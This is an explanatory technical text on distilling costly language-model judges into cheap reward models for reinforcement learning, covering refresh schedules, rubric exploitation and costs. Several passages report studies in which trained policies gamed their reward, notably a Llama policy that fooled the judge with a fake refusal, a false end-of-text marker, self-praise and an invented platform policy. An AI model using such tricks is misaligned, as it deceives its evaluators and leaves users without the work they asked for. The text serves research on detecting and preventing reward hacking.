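The direct scorer with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it failed. Liu and colleagues had the reference judge write a rubric for each instruction to give direct scorers some of the benefit of its reasoning. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter scorer's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added only two points once the scorer was trained, and the policies still exploited it.

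Learning from the reference judge's reasoning seems to have been essential. At 4 billion parameters, students that learned to reason through GRPO alone, using only the judge's scores, agreed with the judge nearly as well as students that had learned from its reasoning. But policies trained against them failed in much the same way as those trained against direct scorers. Longer reasoning also helped. Among the 8-billion-parameter students, exploitation was most severe with the one that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning, less severe with the one that averaged 200, and least severe with the one that averaged 982.

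Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge's reasoning provides more detailed supervision than its final score. A direct scorer can do well on familiar responses by learning which features usually accompany a high score, but a student that has learned the judge's method may match its verdict more reliably on unfamiliar ones. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not separate it from other effects of the extra training text.

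A reasoning student costs much more than a scalar model. The researchers trained each policy on 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs and ran its reasoning student on another 32, for about 120 hours. Judging therefore took about 3,840 GPU-hours, half the total, which would cost about $7,680 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Training the student took two or three passes through the data, at about 10 hours per pass on eight GPUs, then 20 to 40 hours of GRPO on 32 GPUs. At the same price, this training would cost between $1,600 and $3,040, compared with $200 for the first training of the scalar model in the invented run.

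The best student also wrote nearly as many tokens as the hypothetical judge, so it would save money only because each token is cheaper. If the original judge graded the whole rubric in one call, it would cost $3,584 over the run, and training a student on this scale could use up most of the saving. If it made one call per criterion, it would cost $28,672, and much of the saving would remain after training.

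### How the policies deceived the reference judge

When Liu and colleagues read the responses behind the high scores, they found that the Llama policy had learned to deceive the reference judge. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The response refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker that made the response appear to have ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and the made-up text of a policy prohibiting exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9.

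The researchers inspected more than 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's instructions already warned about responses designed to manipulate the score and marked where each response began and ended. The judge still did not detect the trick after several further changes to the instructions.

The trick also worked on other judges. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. Of the 28 models in the comparison, only OpenAI's o3 did better, with 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. However, a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning student that compared responses in pairs, scored 86.2% on them, close to o3's 86.8%. This second policy inserted false end-of-text markers, praised itself and invented extra requirements that its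 own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's.

The reasoning students were therefore better specifically at training a policy to score highly with the reference judge. In terms of the decomposition above, their copying error was smaller where it mattered, and the policy then learned to exploit the judging error. The resulting policy was useless to a user who wanted 350 words about habits. The experiment cannot measure judging error because it treats the reference judge's verdict as the truth.

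Policies trained with direct scorers also learned to exploit the reward and ended with low scores from the reference judge, so the results do not show that direct scorers are preferable. A policy trained with a reasoning student might have been better, before the rapid climb, than any policy trained with a direct scorer. Settling this would require people to compare the policies at several points in training, which the researchers did not do.

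*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* provides evidence against a general advantage for reasoning. In its experiments, a policy trained with an answer-only judge reached a higher peak than one trained with a reasoning judge. The studies may disagree partly because their judges' reasoning came from different sources, since the students of Liu and colleagues did badly without access to the reference judge's reasoning.

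Cheap scorers without written reasoning can work for a while. Xie and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-4o's verdicts and kept it fixed, and the policy trained against it improved over 25,600 responses. That run was short compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who used batches of 1,024, so each of their policies produced that many responses in at most 25 steps. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a scalar model failed even with regular updates, as the next section describes.

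An older study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2024), compared a policy trained on a reward model that had learned from a language model's preferences with one trained on scores taken directly from a language model. The direct scores produced the better policy. Direct scoring avoids the errors a reward model makes in copying the language model, but it keeps the language model's own judging errors and requires calling that model for every response.

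### Exploiting the grader and exploiting the rubric

Judges that grade against explicit rubrics have both problems too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the responses against the same rubrics. The training judges had not learned from the panel, so their disagreements with it are not strictly copying errors, but they show what happens when a cheap grader replaces an expensive one.

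Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

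The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the response had only implied or had left out. The rest involved responses that mentioned a related idea or the right general topic without making the required claim. A distilled model could learn these errors, since its training labels would contain them.

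The rubrics were a separate source of failure. The same panel compared responses to medical prompts from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

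Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that required the response to contain something, and under 9% was on criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. After training, the policy satisfied more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. The evidence is correlational and comes from single runs, and the judges without rubrics were also language models. Still, such judges often favour long responses, and here they preferred the shorter ones, so ordinary length bias does not explain the result.

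In this case the rubric was rewarding the wrong thing, so a better copy of the judge would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues improved their rubrics by having GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong responses and add criteria that distinguished the two. With criteria drawn from four varied pairs per prompt, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351, and over-optimization began much later.

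*RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training. It contrasts this with *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which omits a random selection of criteria at every step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. Dropout may make it harder for the policy to tailor responses to particular criteria, but it cannot add criteria missing from the original rubric.

### Which flaws a policy finds

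A judge or distilled model probably has many flaws, and a policy will exploit only some of them during a run. To study such exploitation under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known flaws to a judge. The reward was a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for responses with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. They recorded the rubric score separately so they could see when the policy stopped improving and started collecting the bonus.

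The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On instruction-following prompts, it began exploiting particular words at step 116, a format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It exploited the features more closely associated with success first. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of a successful response containing the feature were 1.09 times those of an unsuccessful one for the words, 0.86 times for the format and 0.53 times for self-praise. This may be because training reinforces features that accompany good work, but does little to spread those found mostly in poor responses.

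This result is worrying for distillation because a student trained on scores can easily learn to reward features that accompany good responses, such as the closing claim in the medical example. The damage can also exceed the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the policy in these experiments scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

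Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first flaw a policy would exploit in judges that had not been deliberately altered. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = N × p × a

where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the pattern, and a is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of rewarded examples the policy initially gets per step.

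The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using seven judges to compare its answers with the correct ones. The 14 patterns included a lone opening brace, an unsupported claim that the answer was correct, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The untrained policy almost never produced these patterns, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning.

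In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In six further runs with two patterns each, the policy again exploited the pattern with higher exposure first every time, even though the other pattern was either more common or more readily accepted.

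A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. Small size alone did not make a judge exploitable. The smallest judge, a half-billion-parameter model trained to check answers, accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

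The policy exploited the reward model only on hard problems. In a group of eight responses, a single accepted response has an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six accepted responses has an advantage of only about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces a successful trick much more strongly on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of the risk in the invented run. If one response in 1,000 ends with the overrated claim, the policy produces about one such response every two steps, or around 500 over the run, even if the claim never becomes more common. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, patterns took over after 234 to 804 rewarded responses, so the claim could plausibly take over before the run ends. The comparison is loose because their judges only accepted or rejected answers, while a distilled model gives graded scores. The estimate also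 covers only patterns the developer already knows to look for.

Fixing one flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs after blocking the pattern the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy exploited another pattern instead, 10 or 20 steps later than before.

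## Refreshing the cheap model during training

A refresh retrains the distilled reward model on the judge's verdicts about current responses. This can correct errors the reward model made in copying the judge, but not the judge's own errors. In the medical example, suppose nine in ten responses now ended with the overrated closing claim. A set of 4,000 new training responses would then contain about 3,600 examples of the claim, compared with about eight in the original 8,000.

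### One refresh, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical run pauses at step 250 for a refresh. The training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the policy's current weights. The policy then writes 8 responses to each of 625 prompts, or 5,000 in all. The program could instead reuse the responses from the last ten steps, which would be slightly out of date but need no extra generation.

The judge grades the 5,000 responses with the same rubrics as before. That takes 40,000 calls, which finish in about 13 minutes if each lasts 10 seconds and 512 run at once. The developer sets aside the responses to 125 prompts for testing and retrains the distilled model on the other 4,000 responses, usually with some of the older labels mixed in.

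Before the run resumes, the developer compares the old and new versions of the distilled model on the 1,000 test responses, using the advantage correlation described earlier. The new version should agree with the judge better than the old one does on these responses, without being much worse on the original test set. Ye and Benton found that measuring this correlation with little noise takes on the order of 1,000 gradings.

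A good result on this test does not guarantee progress. In some of Ye and Benton's experiments, the refreshed grader correlated positively with the expensive judge, but the judge's scores for the policy trained on it still fell. A first-order estimate like the one derived earlier also predicted improvement in most cases where the judge's score was falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long responses, are part of the cause.

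After a refresh, the same response may earn a different reward than before. Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a fixed reward, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, have worked without modification despite such changes. Methods that reuse stored responses can rescore them after each refresh. A uniform shift in the new model's scores doesn't affect GRPO, but it makes the logged rewards from before and after the refresh hard to compare.

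### Online updates with human labels

At each of the 19 retrainings in a summarization run, Ziegler and colleagues went back to the original language model, added a new randomly initialized output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The policy kept its current weights. The number of labels they wanted by episode n was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/E)²]

where N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N is the total for the run, and E is the total number of episodes. Halfway through the run, the bracket equals 0.75, so the researchers collected three quarters of the new labels in the first half. They spaced the retrainings evenly by label count, which concentrated them early in the run as well. Three refreshes on the same pattern would fall at about steps 134, 293 and 500 of the invented run, compared with steps 250, 500 and 750 for even spacing.

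Their evidence for updating is less exact than the 71% preference mentioned earlier suggests. The paper's introduction gives that figure for summaries of Reddit posts, but its table of human evaluations gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. Both policies in each comparison used 60,000 labels, so the advantage came from when the researchers collected them. They also warned that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

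Continuous updating was hard to run. A bug in data collection, reward-model training or policy training could stop the whole system, and by the time the researchers identified an unreliable labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels. They recommended working in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains, as in the cycle above. Using a judge avoids the staffing problems, but a provider could change the model behind it, or a program could misread its verdicts. Pausing between batches gives the developer time to notice such faults before the bad labels affect the policy.

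*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic updated their models roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose the better of two responses. The researchers mixed these choices with the existing data, trained new preference models on the mixture, and then trained new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

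They also ran a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter policies. One was trained with a preference model that learned from about 44,000 comparisons in the original dataset. The other was trained with a preference model that learned from a dataset of the same size, split evenly between original data, responses that an earlier preference model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports adding newer and better responses to the data, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the updated policies because the second dataset also included the best-of-several responses.

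Grading also became harder as the policies improved. The final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the original data, 70% of those from the best-of-several responses, and 67% of those from the updated policies. A refreshed model may therefore score lower on current responses than the first model did at the start, even if the refresh worked.

### When to refresh

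The simplest schedule is to refresh the reward model at fixed intervals. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses the shortest interval, updating its reward model at every training iteration, just before using it to score the rest of the data. A developer can also refresh only when the judge's scores for the current policy start to fall. This uses fewer labels if the reward model stays accurate longer than expected, but the judge must still grade the policy's outputs regularly, and the policy will already have gotten somewhat worse by the time the fall is visible.

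Ye and Benton used a trigger for graders updated through their prompts, refreshing them once the judge's score had dropped by at least one standard deviation. They refreshed fine-tuned graders at fixed intervals, and the results did not depend much on the interval's exact length. A trigger has some appeal because the start of over-optimization varied a good deal between runs. However, they found over-optimization difficult to reverse, which favours refreshing early.

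Some reward models may not need a refresh. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge's probabilities once, on answers from four other models, then froze the judge and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 25,600 responses to problems with known answers. On the policy's responses, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rate by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional way of reading the same model. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The run was short, though, and a judge of correctness may be harder to exploit than a judge of style or advice.

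### What to keep

A developer can continue training the existing distilled model or restart from the original language model. Continuing is cheaper, but training only on recent responses may make the model forget what it learned from older ones. Ziegler's and Bai's teams retrained on old and new labels together. In the invented run, the first training costs $200 for 10,000 labelled responses, so each refresh that continues on 5,000 new ones would cost about $100. Restarting on everything collected so far would cost about $300, $400 and $500 for the three refreshes, which is $900 more in total than continuing.

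Experimental evidence supports keeping examples of poor behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside a policy that controlled a simulated running robot. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from random weights. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds of labelling, with the same number of labels, it performed better but the new policies performed worse.

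With the longest training, most of the labelled examples showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to distinguish between good runs but could not guide an untrained policy towards them. In a simpler simulation, they largely removed the problem by averaging the scores of five reward models. The effect may be weaker when training a language model to write, because both tasks were far simpler than writing and a language model does not restart from random behaviour. Keeping old labels still costs nothing unless the rubric has changed since the judge produced them, in which case regrading the original 10,000 responses would cost $560.

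The policy can resume training from its current checkpoint, an earlier one, or its original weights. The current checkpoint preserves the most training, but it is a poor choice if the judge's score has already fallen. The developer can then resume from a checkpoint saved before the drop and keep the labels on the degraded responses to train the distilled model to score such responses lower.

Restarting the policy's training costs more. Repeating all 1,000 steps would cost about $1,390, assuming $16 an hour for hardware and 312 seconds per step as before. Ye and Benton tested restarting with graders saved at different points in their story-writing runs. New policies trained on the second and third graders reached the performance of direct training on the judge's scores, but a new policy trained on the first grader, which had seen only the original policy's responses, did not. All the graders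 agreed with the judge about equally well on responses close to the original policy's, but the later graders agreed with it better on responses produced after several hundred steps.

A refreshed reward model can still fail when a new policy trains on it for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies with repaired reward functions in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control. The new policies came close to the best possible performance in all three, but the glucose policy got worse when training continued for many more steps than the repair process had used.

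### Refreshing a grader in two writing tasks

Ye and Benton ran the most detailed test of refreshing with a language-model judge. They studied how much a small amount of expert feedback could achieve, using strong language models in place of human experts. In effect, they distilled an expensive judge into a cheaper grader.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on 500 suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a critique of each story, considered what score it deserved and rated it out of 100. In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment in about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned at length about each plan, then wrote a detailed report and a score. The training set for this task had about 300 proposals. In both tasks, the cheap grader and the policy started as the same model.

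The researchers first trained policies directly on the expensive judges' scores, which raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They measured the cheaper methods against these gains, so a method that raised the story score by 19.5 points would have recovered 50% of the performance gap. The percentages are somewhat approximate because the researchers chose the endpoint of training by hand, as training for longer made the responses repetitive.

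When the cheap model graded responses using only the judge's prompt, training recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. These figures use the best checkpoint before the judge's score declined.

### Updating by prompt and by fine-tuning

One way to refresh such a grader is to change its prompt. The strong model read ten responses with its own gradings and the cheap model's, then wrote a rubric to bring the cheap model's gradings closer to its own. The researchers generated several rubrics in parallel and used the three whose gradings agreed best with the judge's on held-out responses. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly a fiftieth of what direct training used. The researchers used most of those gradings to choose between prompts and check for over-optimization.

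Almost all the improvement came from the first refresh. After training against one rubric, the policy wrote stories that were harder for the cheap model to grade, and new rubrics did not restore the model's original agreement with the judge. For research plans, the rubrics recovered about 35%, slightly less than the cheap model had recovered with the judge's own prompt. Putting complete example gradings in the prompt also worked poorly, except when each story topic had its own examples. That version recovered about 35% with around 5,000 gradings, but it did not help with research plans.

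*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a related method for a model that proposes ways to improve other models. A second model predicts how much each proposal will help, using records of earlier results in its prompt. The researchers periodically carry out some of the highly rated proposals and add the actual results to the records. The predictor's weights never change, so the only extra work is running the chosen proposals.

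Fine-tuning worked much better for Ye and Benton. They trained the cheap grader to write the judge's entire grading, including the critique and the score, then updated it at fixed intervals with gradings of the policy's latest responses. They tried several update schedules.

| Task and schedule | Gradings before training | Steps between refreshes | New gradings per refresh | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
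| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, the heavy schedule used about a third as many expert gradings as direct training, and the ultra-light schedule about a twentieth. These figures are consistent with roughly three refreshes, which would total 50,000 gradings for the heavy schedule and 7,500 for the ultra-light one. The ultra-light schedule matched the light one with a third of the data, but made nine passes through each batch instead of three. Both of these schedules became unstable late in training, and the researchers suggest that better settings might have prevented this.

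Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch of gradings before training starts, because fine-tuning on a few gradings initially made the cheap model agree less with the judge than it had with a prompt alone. Agreement improved only with more data and repeated passes.

They also tried having the cheap model read the judge's feedback and then write its own gradings. They discarded gradings that mentioned the feedback and trained the cheap model on the rest, so that it learned to reach similar conclusions without seeing the feedback. This also recovered about 80% of the gap for stories, and it worked equally well when the cheap model saw only the judge's written comments and never its scores. The comments alone therefore seem to contain most of the information the cheap model needs.

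### Training on scores alone

Ye and Benton distilled Claude Opus 4.1 into a reward model by adding a scalar head to Qwen3-8B and training it to predict Opus's score for each story, without the written feedback. The reward model received as much data as the grader on the heavy schedule and was updated during the run, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. The grader, which was trained on full gradings, recovered the whole gap.

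Each refresh sharply raised the scalar model's agreement with the judge on current stories. That agreement then fell over the next few hundred steps, and so did the judge's score for the policy. The updated model had apparently learned to grade the stories it had just seen, but not those the policy would write next. More frequent refreshes might have helped, but the experiments did not test this.

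One grader learned from the judge's comments and wrote its own before scoring, while the other did neither. A scalar model that learned to predict the judge's comments during training, but wrote nothing when scoring, would help separate the effect of learning from comments from the effect of writing them. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text matters, since their reasoning students that learned from scores alone did badly even though they wrote out their reasoning. The scalar result comes from one task and one model, and Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds.

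A grader that writes costs more to run than the scalar model. At the small-model prices used earlier, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 1,000 would cost $0.00028 per response, compared with $0.0001 for the scalar model. Scoring the whole invented run would cost about $143 instead of $51. Grading each of the eight criteria separately would raise this to about $1,147. Renting hardware could cost more still. Liu and colleagues' reasoning students cost about $0.006 per response at the assumed GPU price, or about $3,200 for a run of this size, nearly as much as a judge that grades the whole rubric in one call. The labels cost the same whether the grader learns from scores or full gradings, because the judge writes out its reasoning either way.

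### Why a linear probe lasted longer

A result from Xie and colleagues seems to contradict this one. Their probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved a policy without being refreshed. But the probe generated no text and learned from far fewer labels, and the two experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Scalar head | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | Science questions |
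| Label | One score out of 100 | Yes or no for each of 6 to 11 criteria |
| Weights trained | The whole model and the head | Only the probe |
| Labelled responses | 20,000, plus 10,000 per refresh | 500 |
| Result | Over-optimized within 200 steps of each update | Policy better than the original at step 800 |
| Responses scored by then | At most 12,800 | 25,600 |
| Evaluator | Claude Opus 4.1, which also supplied the labels | GPT-4o, which also supplied the labels |

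The number of labels can't explain the difference, since the scalar head had at least 40 times as many labelled responses. Run length doesn't easily explain it either, because the probe lasted for more steps and more responses, but a step may have changed the two policies by different amounts. Ye and Benton also used no KL penalty, so their reward didn't penalize the policy for drifting.

The form of the labels is a plausible explanation. The probe scored each criterion separately, so a response had to appear to satisfy several specific requirements to earn a high reward. A model that gives the whole story a single score could rely more on general signs of quality, which a policy can imitate. Liu and colleagues' direct scorers failed even with rubrics, but they read the whole rubric and gave one score, so their failure doesn't show whether separate verdicts would help.

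The task may matter as much. A criterion for a science answer usually asks for a particular fact or step, while a story's quality depends on taste and on the work as a whole. Freezing the language model could also have protected the probe, because training only a small set of weights makes it harder to fit quirks of the labelled responses. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same task, which would be the obvious way to separate these explanations.

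The probe's success is less certain because the two studies evaluated their policies differently. Ye and Benton followed the judge's score during training and could see it rise and fall. Xie and colleagues compared their policies only at step 800, which can't show whether a policy had been better earlier. Their larger probes also produced worse policies, so the method did not work reliably even on science questions.

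A developer with a rubric judge could run the missing comparison fairly cheaply. They could use the same verdicts to train one scalar model on the eight separate criteria and another on the weighted total, with no extra labels. Training a policy on each for 200 steps of the invented run would cost about $555 in hardware, not counting any further grading by the judge.

### Refreshing without new labels

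Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, avoid the cost of new labels by having the reward model learn from its own scores. Their method, called SAVE, adds a second output to the model, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's responses to it. For prompt x and response y, the method calculates

a = R(x, y) − V(x)

where R is the reward model's score and V is the predicted average. Responses with a positive value count as good examples and those with a negative value as bad ones. At first, SAVE discards responses that score within about 1.1 points of the average. It gradually relaxes this limit, and from halfway through the run it uses all of them. Training pushes the good examples' scores further above the predicted average and the bad ones' further below it, then adjusts the prediction to match the new scores. The policy trains on the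 updated scores, and the cycle repeats at every step.

The separate prediction is meant to prevent false contrasts. In one example, a passage about early colour film received two correct topic labels, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.469 and 7.719. A simpler method that treats the highest score as good and the lowest as bad would learn to prefer the second. Both scores were above the average of 5.375 that SAVE predicted for this prompt, so SAVE treated both labels as good.

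The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and ran SAVE for 320 steps. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 with a 4-billion-parameter policy and to 76.7 with a weaker one. Training it further on ordinary preference data instead raised its accuracy to 76.4, so most of the gain with the weaker policy might have been possible without SAVE. The 4-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7 with standard GRPO and 53.3 when it trained alongside the changing reward model. A new policy trained on the final reward model scored 54.2. SAVE increased training time from 26 to 29 hours and peak GPU memory from 50 to 62 gigabytes.

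These gains are small but show that a reward model can learn something from its own scores, perhaps by becoming more consistent on distinctions it already gets mostly right. But SAVE cannot detect when a high score is wrong, so it is an inexpensive supplement to the judge's verdicts and cannot replace them. In the medical example, the distilled model scored the four responses 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. If the predicted average were 0.85, both responses with the overrated closing claim would count as good examples, and training would raise their scores further. The judge scored them 0.65 and 0.75, below the response with only the invented guideline, and a refresh with its verdicts would correct the order.

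### The cost of refreshing

Three refreshes of 5,000 responses each would add 15,000 labels to the invented run. The labels would cost $840 at $0.056 each, and the three retrainings would cost $300. Including the initial labels, initial training and scoring, the distilled model would cost $1,951 over the run, $26,721 less than using the judge throughout. If the judge graded the whole rubric in one call, the three refreshes would cost $405 and the saving would be $2,858.

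The label counts are close to those of the light schedule for stories, which started with 9,000 gradings and added 4,500 at each refresh. That schedule was used with a grader that wrote out its assessments, so it provides little evidence of how long a scalar model would last. If a scalar model in the invented run also failed within 200 steps, refreshes at steps 250, 500 and 750 would come too late.

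The failure might depend on how many responses the policy has trained on rather than how many steps it has taken. The story-writing policy produced 64 responses per step, so its 200 steps correspond to only 25 steps of the invented run. Refreshing every 25 steps would take 39 refreshes and cost $14,820 with separate calls, about half the price of judging every response that way. With a judge that grades the whole rubric in one call, the refreshes would cost $5,265, more than the $3,584 needed to use that judge throughout. If each refresh used only 1,000 labels and the cost of retraining fell in proportion, from $100 to $20, the 39 refreshes would cost $2,964 with separate calls and $1,053 with one call per response, and distilling would save money with either judge. If each retraining still cost $100, the refreshes would cost $6,084 and $4,173, and distilling would save nothing with the cheaper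 judge.

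## Choosing which responses the judge sees

In the invented run, the policy writes 128,000 responses between refreshes, and the judge grades 5,000 of them. Choosing those 5,000 carefully, which researchers call active learning, might improve the reward model more than choosing them at random.

The developer can pick responses at random, or pick those where the distilled model is uncertain, disagrees with the judge, or gives its highest scores. The best rule depends on how the verdicts will be used. A verdict used as a training label has to improve the distilled model's scores for many later responses. Under routing, a verdict goes straight into the reward and corrects only the response or comparison that the judge graded.

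### Four selection rules

Random selection is a sound default for training labels, because the labelled responses then resemble those the distilled model has to score. But it finds few examples of rare flaws. If one response in 1,000 ends with the overrated closing claim from the medical example, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five such responses. Choosing responses that the distilled model is uncertain how to score would find more, provided it is uncertain about such claims.

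Disagreement with the judge is harder to use because the developer has to call the judge to discover it. Selecting by disagreement can pick instructive examples from responses the judge has already graded, but it can't reduce the number of calls. The developer can instead train several small models and have the judge label the responses on which they disagree. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists this method, known as query by committee, among the established strategies of active learning.

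The argument for sending high-scoring responses to the judge comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that errors among the best responses do the most damage. They calculated that a reward model allows a nearly optimal win rate if it correctly identifies and orders roughly the top 40% of responses. In the medical example, the distilled model scored the four responses 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. If the judge regraded only the top two, their scores would fall to 0.65 and 0.75, and the ranking of all four would match the judge's with two judge calls instead of four.

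This rule works better for assigning rewards than for collecting training labels. It misses good responses that the distilled model underrates, and a model retrained only on strong responses may get worse at recognizing weak ones.

Sending only some of a group's responses to the judge can distort GRPO's advantages, because a distilled model's overly high scores cancel out only when the whole group is inflated equally. For example, if four responses all deserve 0.70, the distilled model might give each of them 0.80. If the judge then regrades one and returns 0.70, that response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, even though all four are equally good. Sending whole groups to the judge avoids this, as does correcting the distilled model's average score first.

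Any rule except random selection also biases an estimate of average quality. Suppose the judge gives 0.40 to the tenth of the policy's responses that have a flaw and 0.70 to the rest. The true average is 0.67, but if half of the selected responses have the flaw, their average is 0.55. The error also changes as the policy and the distilled model change, so even the trend is unreliable. An audit therefore needs its own random sample.

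### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the distilled model gives each of two responses a 50% chance of being better. The responses may be equally good, in which case the judge might choose differently each time it compares them. More labels cannot remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. Alternatively, the model may be uncertain because the responses are unlike anything in its training data. Labels on similar responses would reduce this uncertainty, which is called epistemic.

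The predicted probability does not distinguish the two cases. It can be close to 1 for an unfamiliar pair, where the model has little basis for any prediction. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives some evidence that the gap between scores is a poor way to choose. In its test, a quarter of 500 prompts could be sent to a more reliable grader. Choosing them by the gap between the first judge's scores captured 5% of the best possible gain. Asking that judge for a 95% confidence interval and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%. Choosing by the spread of five independent scores worked about as well as using the intervals.

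Uncertainty is hard to define for a pointwise Bradley–Terry model, the usual kind of scalar reward model, because adding any constant to all its scores for a prompt leaves its training loss unchanged. Suppose one model scores two responses 0.4 and 1.2, and another scores them 5.4 and 6.2. Both give the second response a 69% chance of being better, so their predictions are identical. A developer who measured uncertainty by comparing the models' scores for each response would find a gap of 5 and mistake it for high uncertainty.

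The problem disappears if the model learns from numerical scores, since the labels then fix the zero point of its scale. A developer with several Bradley–Terry models could also compare the differences between the scores each model gives, instead of the scores themselves.

### Sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a pairwise model instead. It reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the difference between their rewards, which doesn't change if the same constant is added to both. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human preferences, with each pair shown in both orders.

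Their uncertainty estimate measures how far a new pair lies from the training data. The method, a spectral-normalized Gaussian process, turns the model's internal state into a list of 4,096 features, φ. After training, one more pass through the data with frozen weights computes a matrix C:

C⁻¹ = τI + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here qᵢ is the model's predicted probability for training pair i, τ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. For a new pair with features φ and raw output g, the uncertainty u and the predicted difference d are

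u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀCφ), d = g / u

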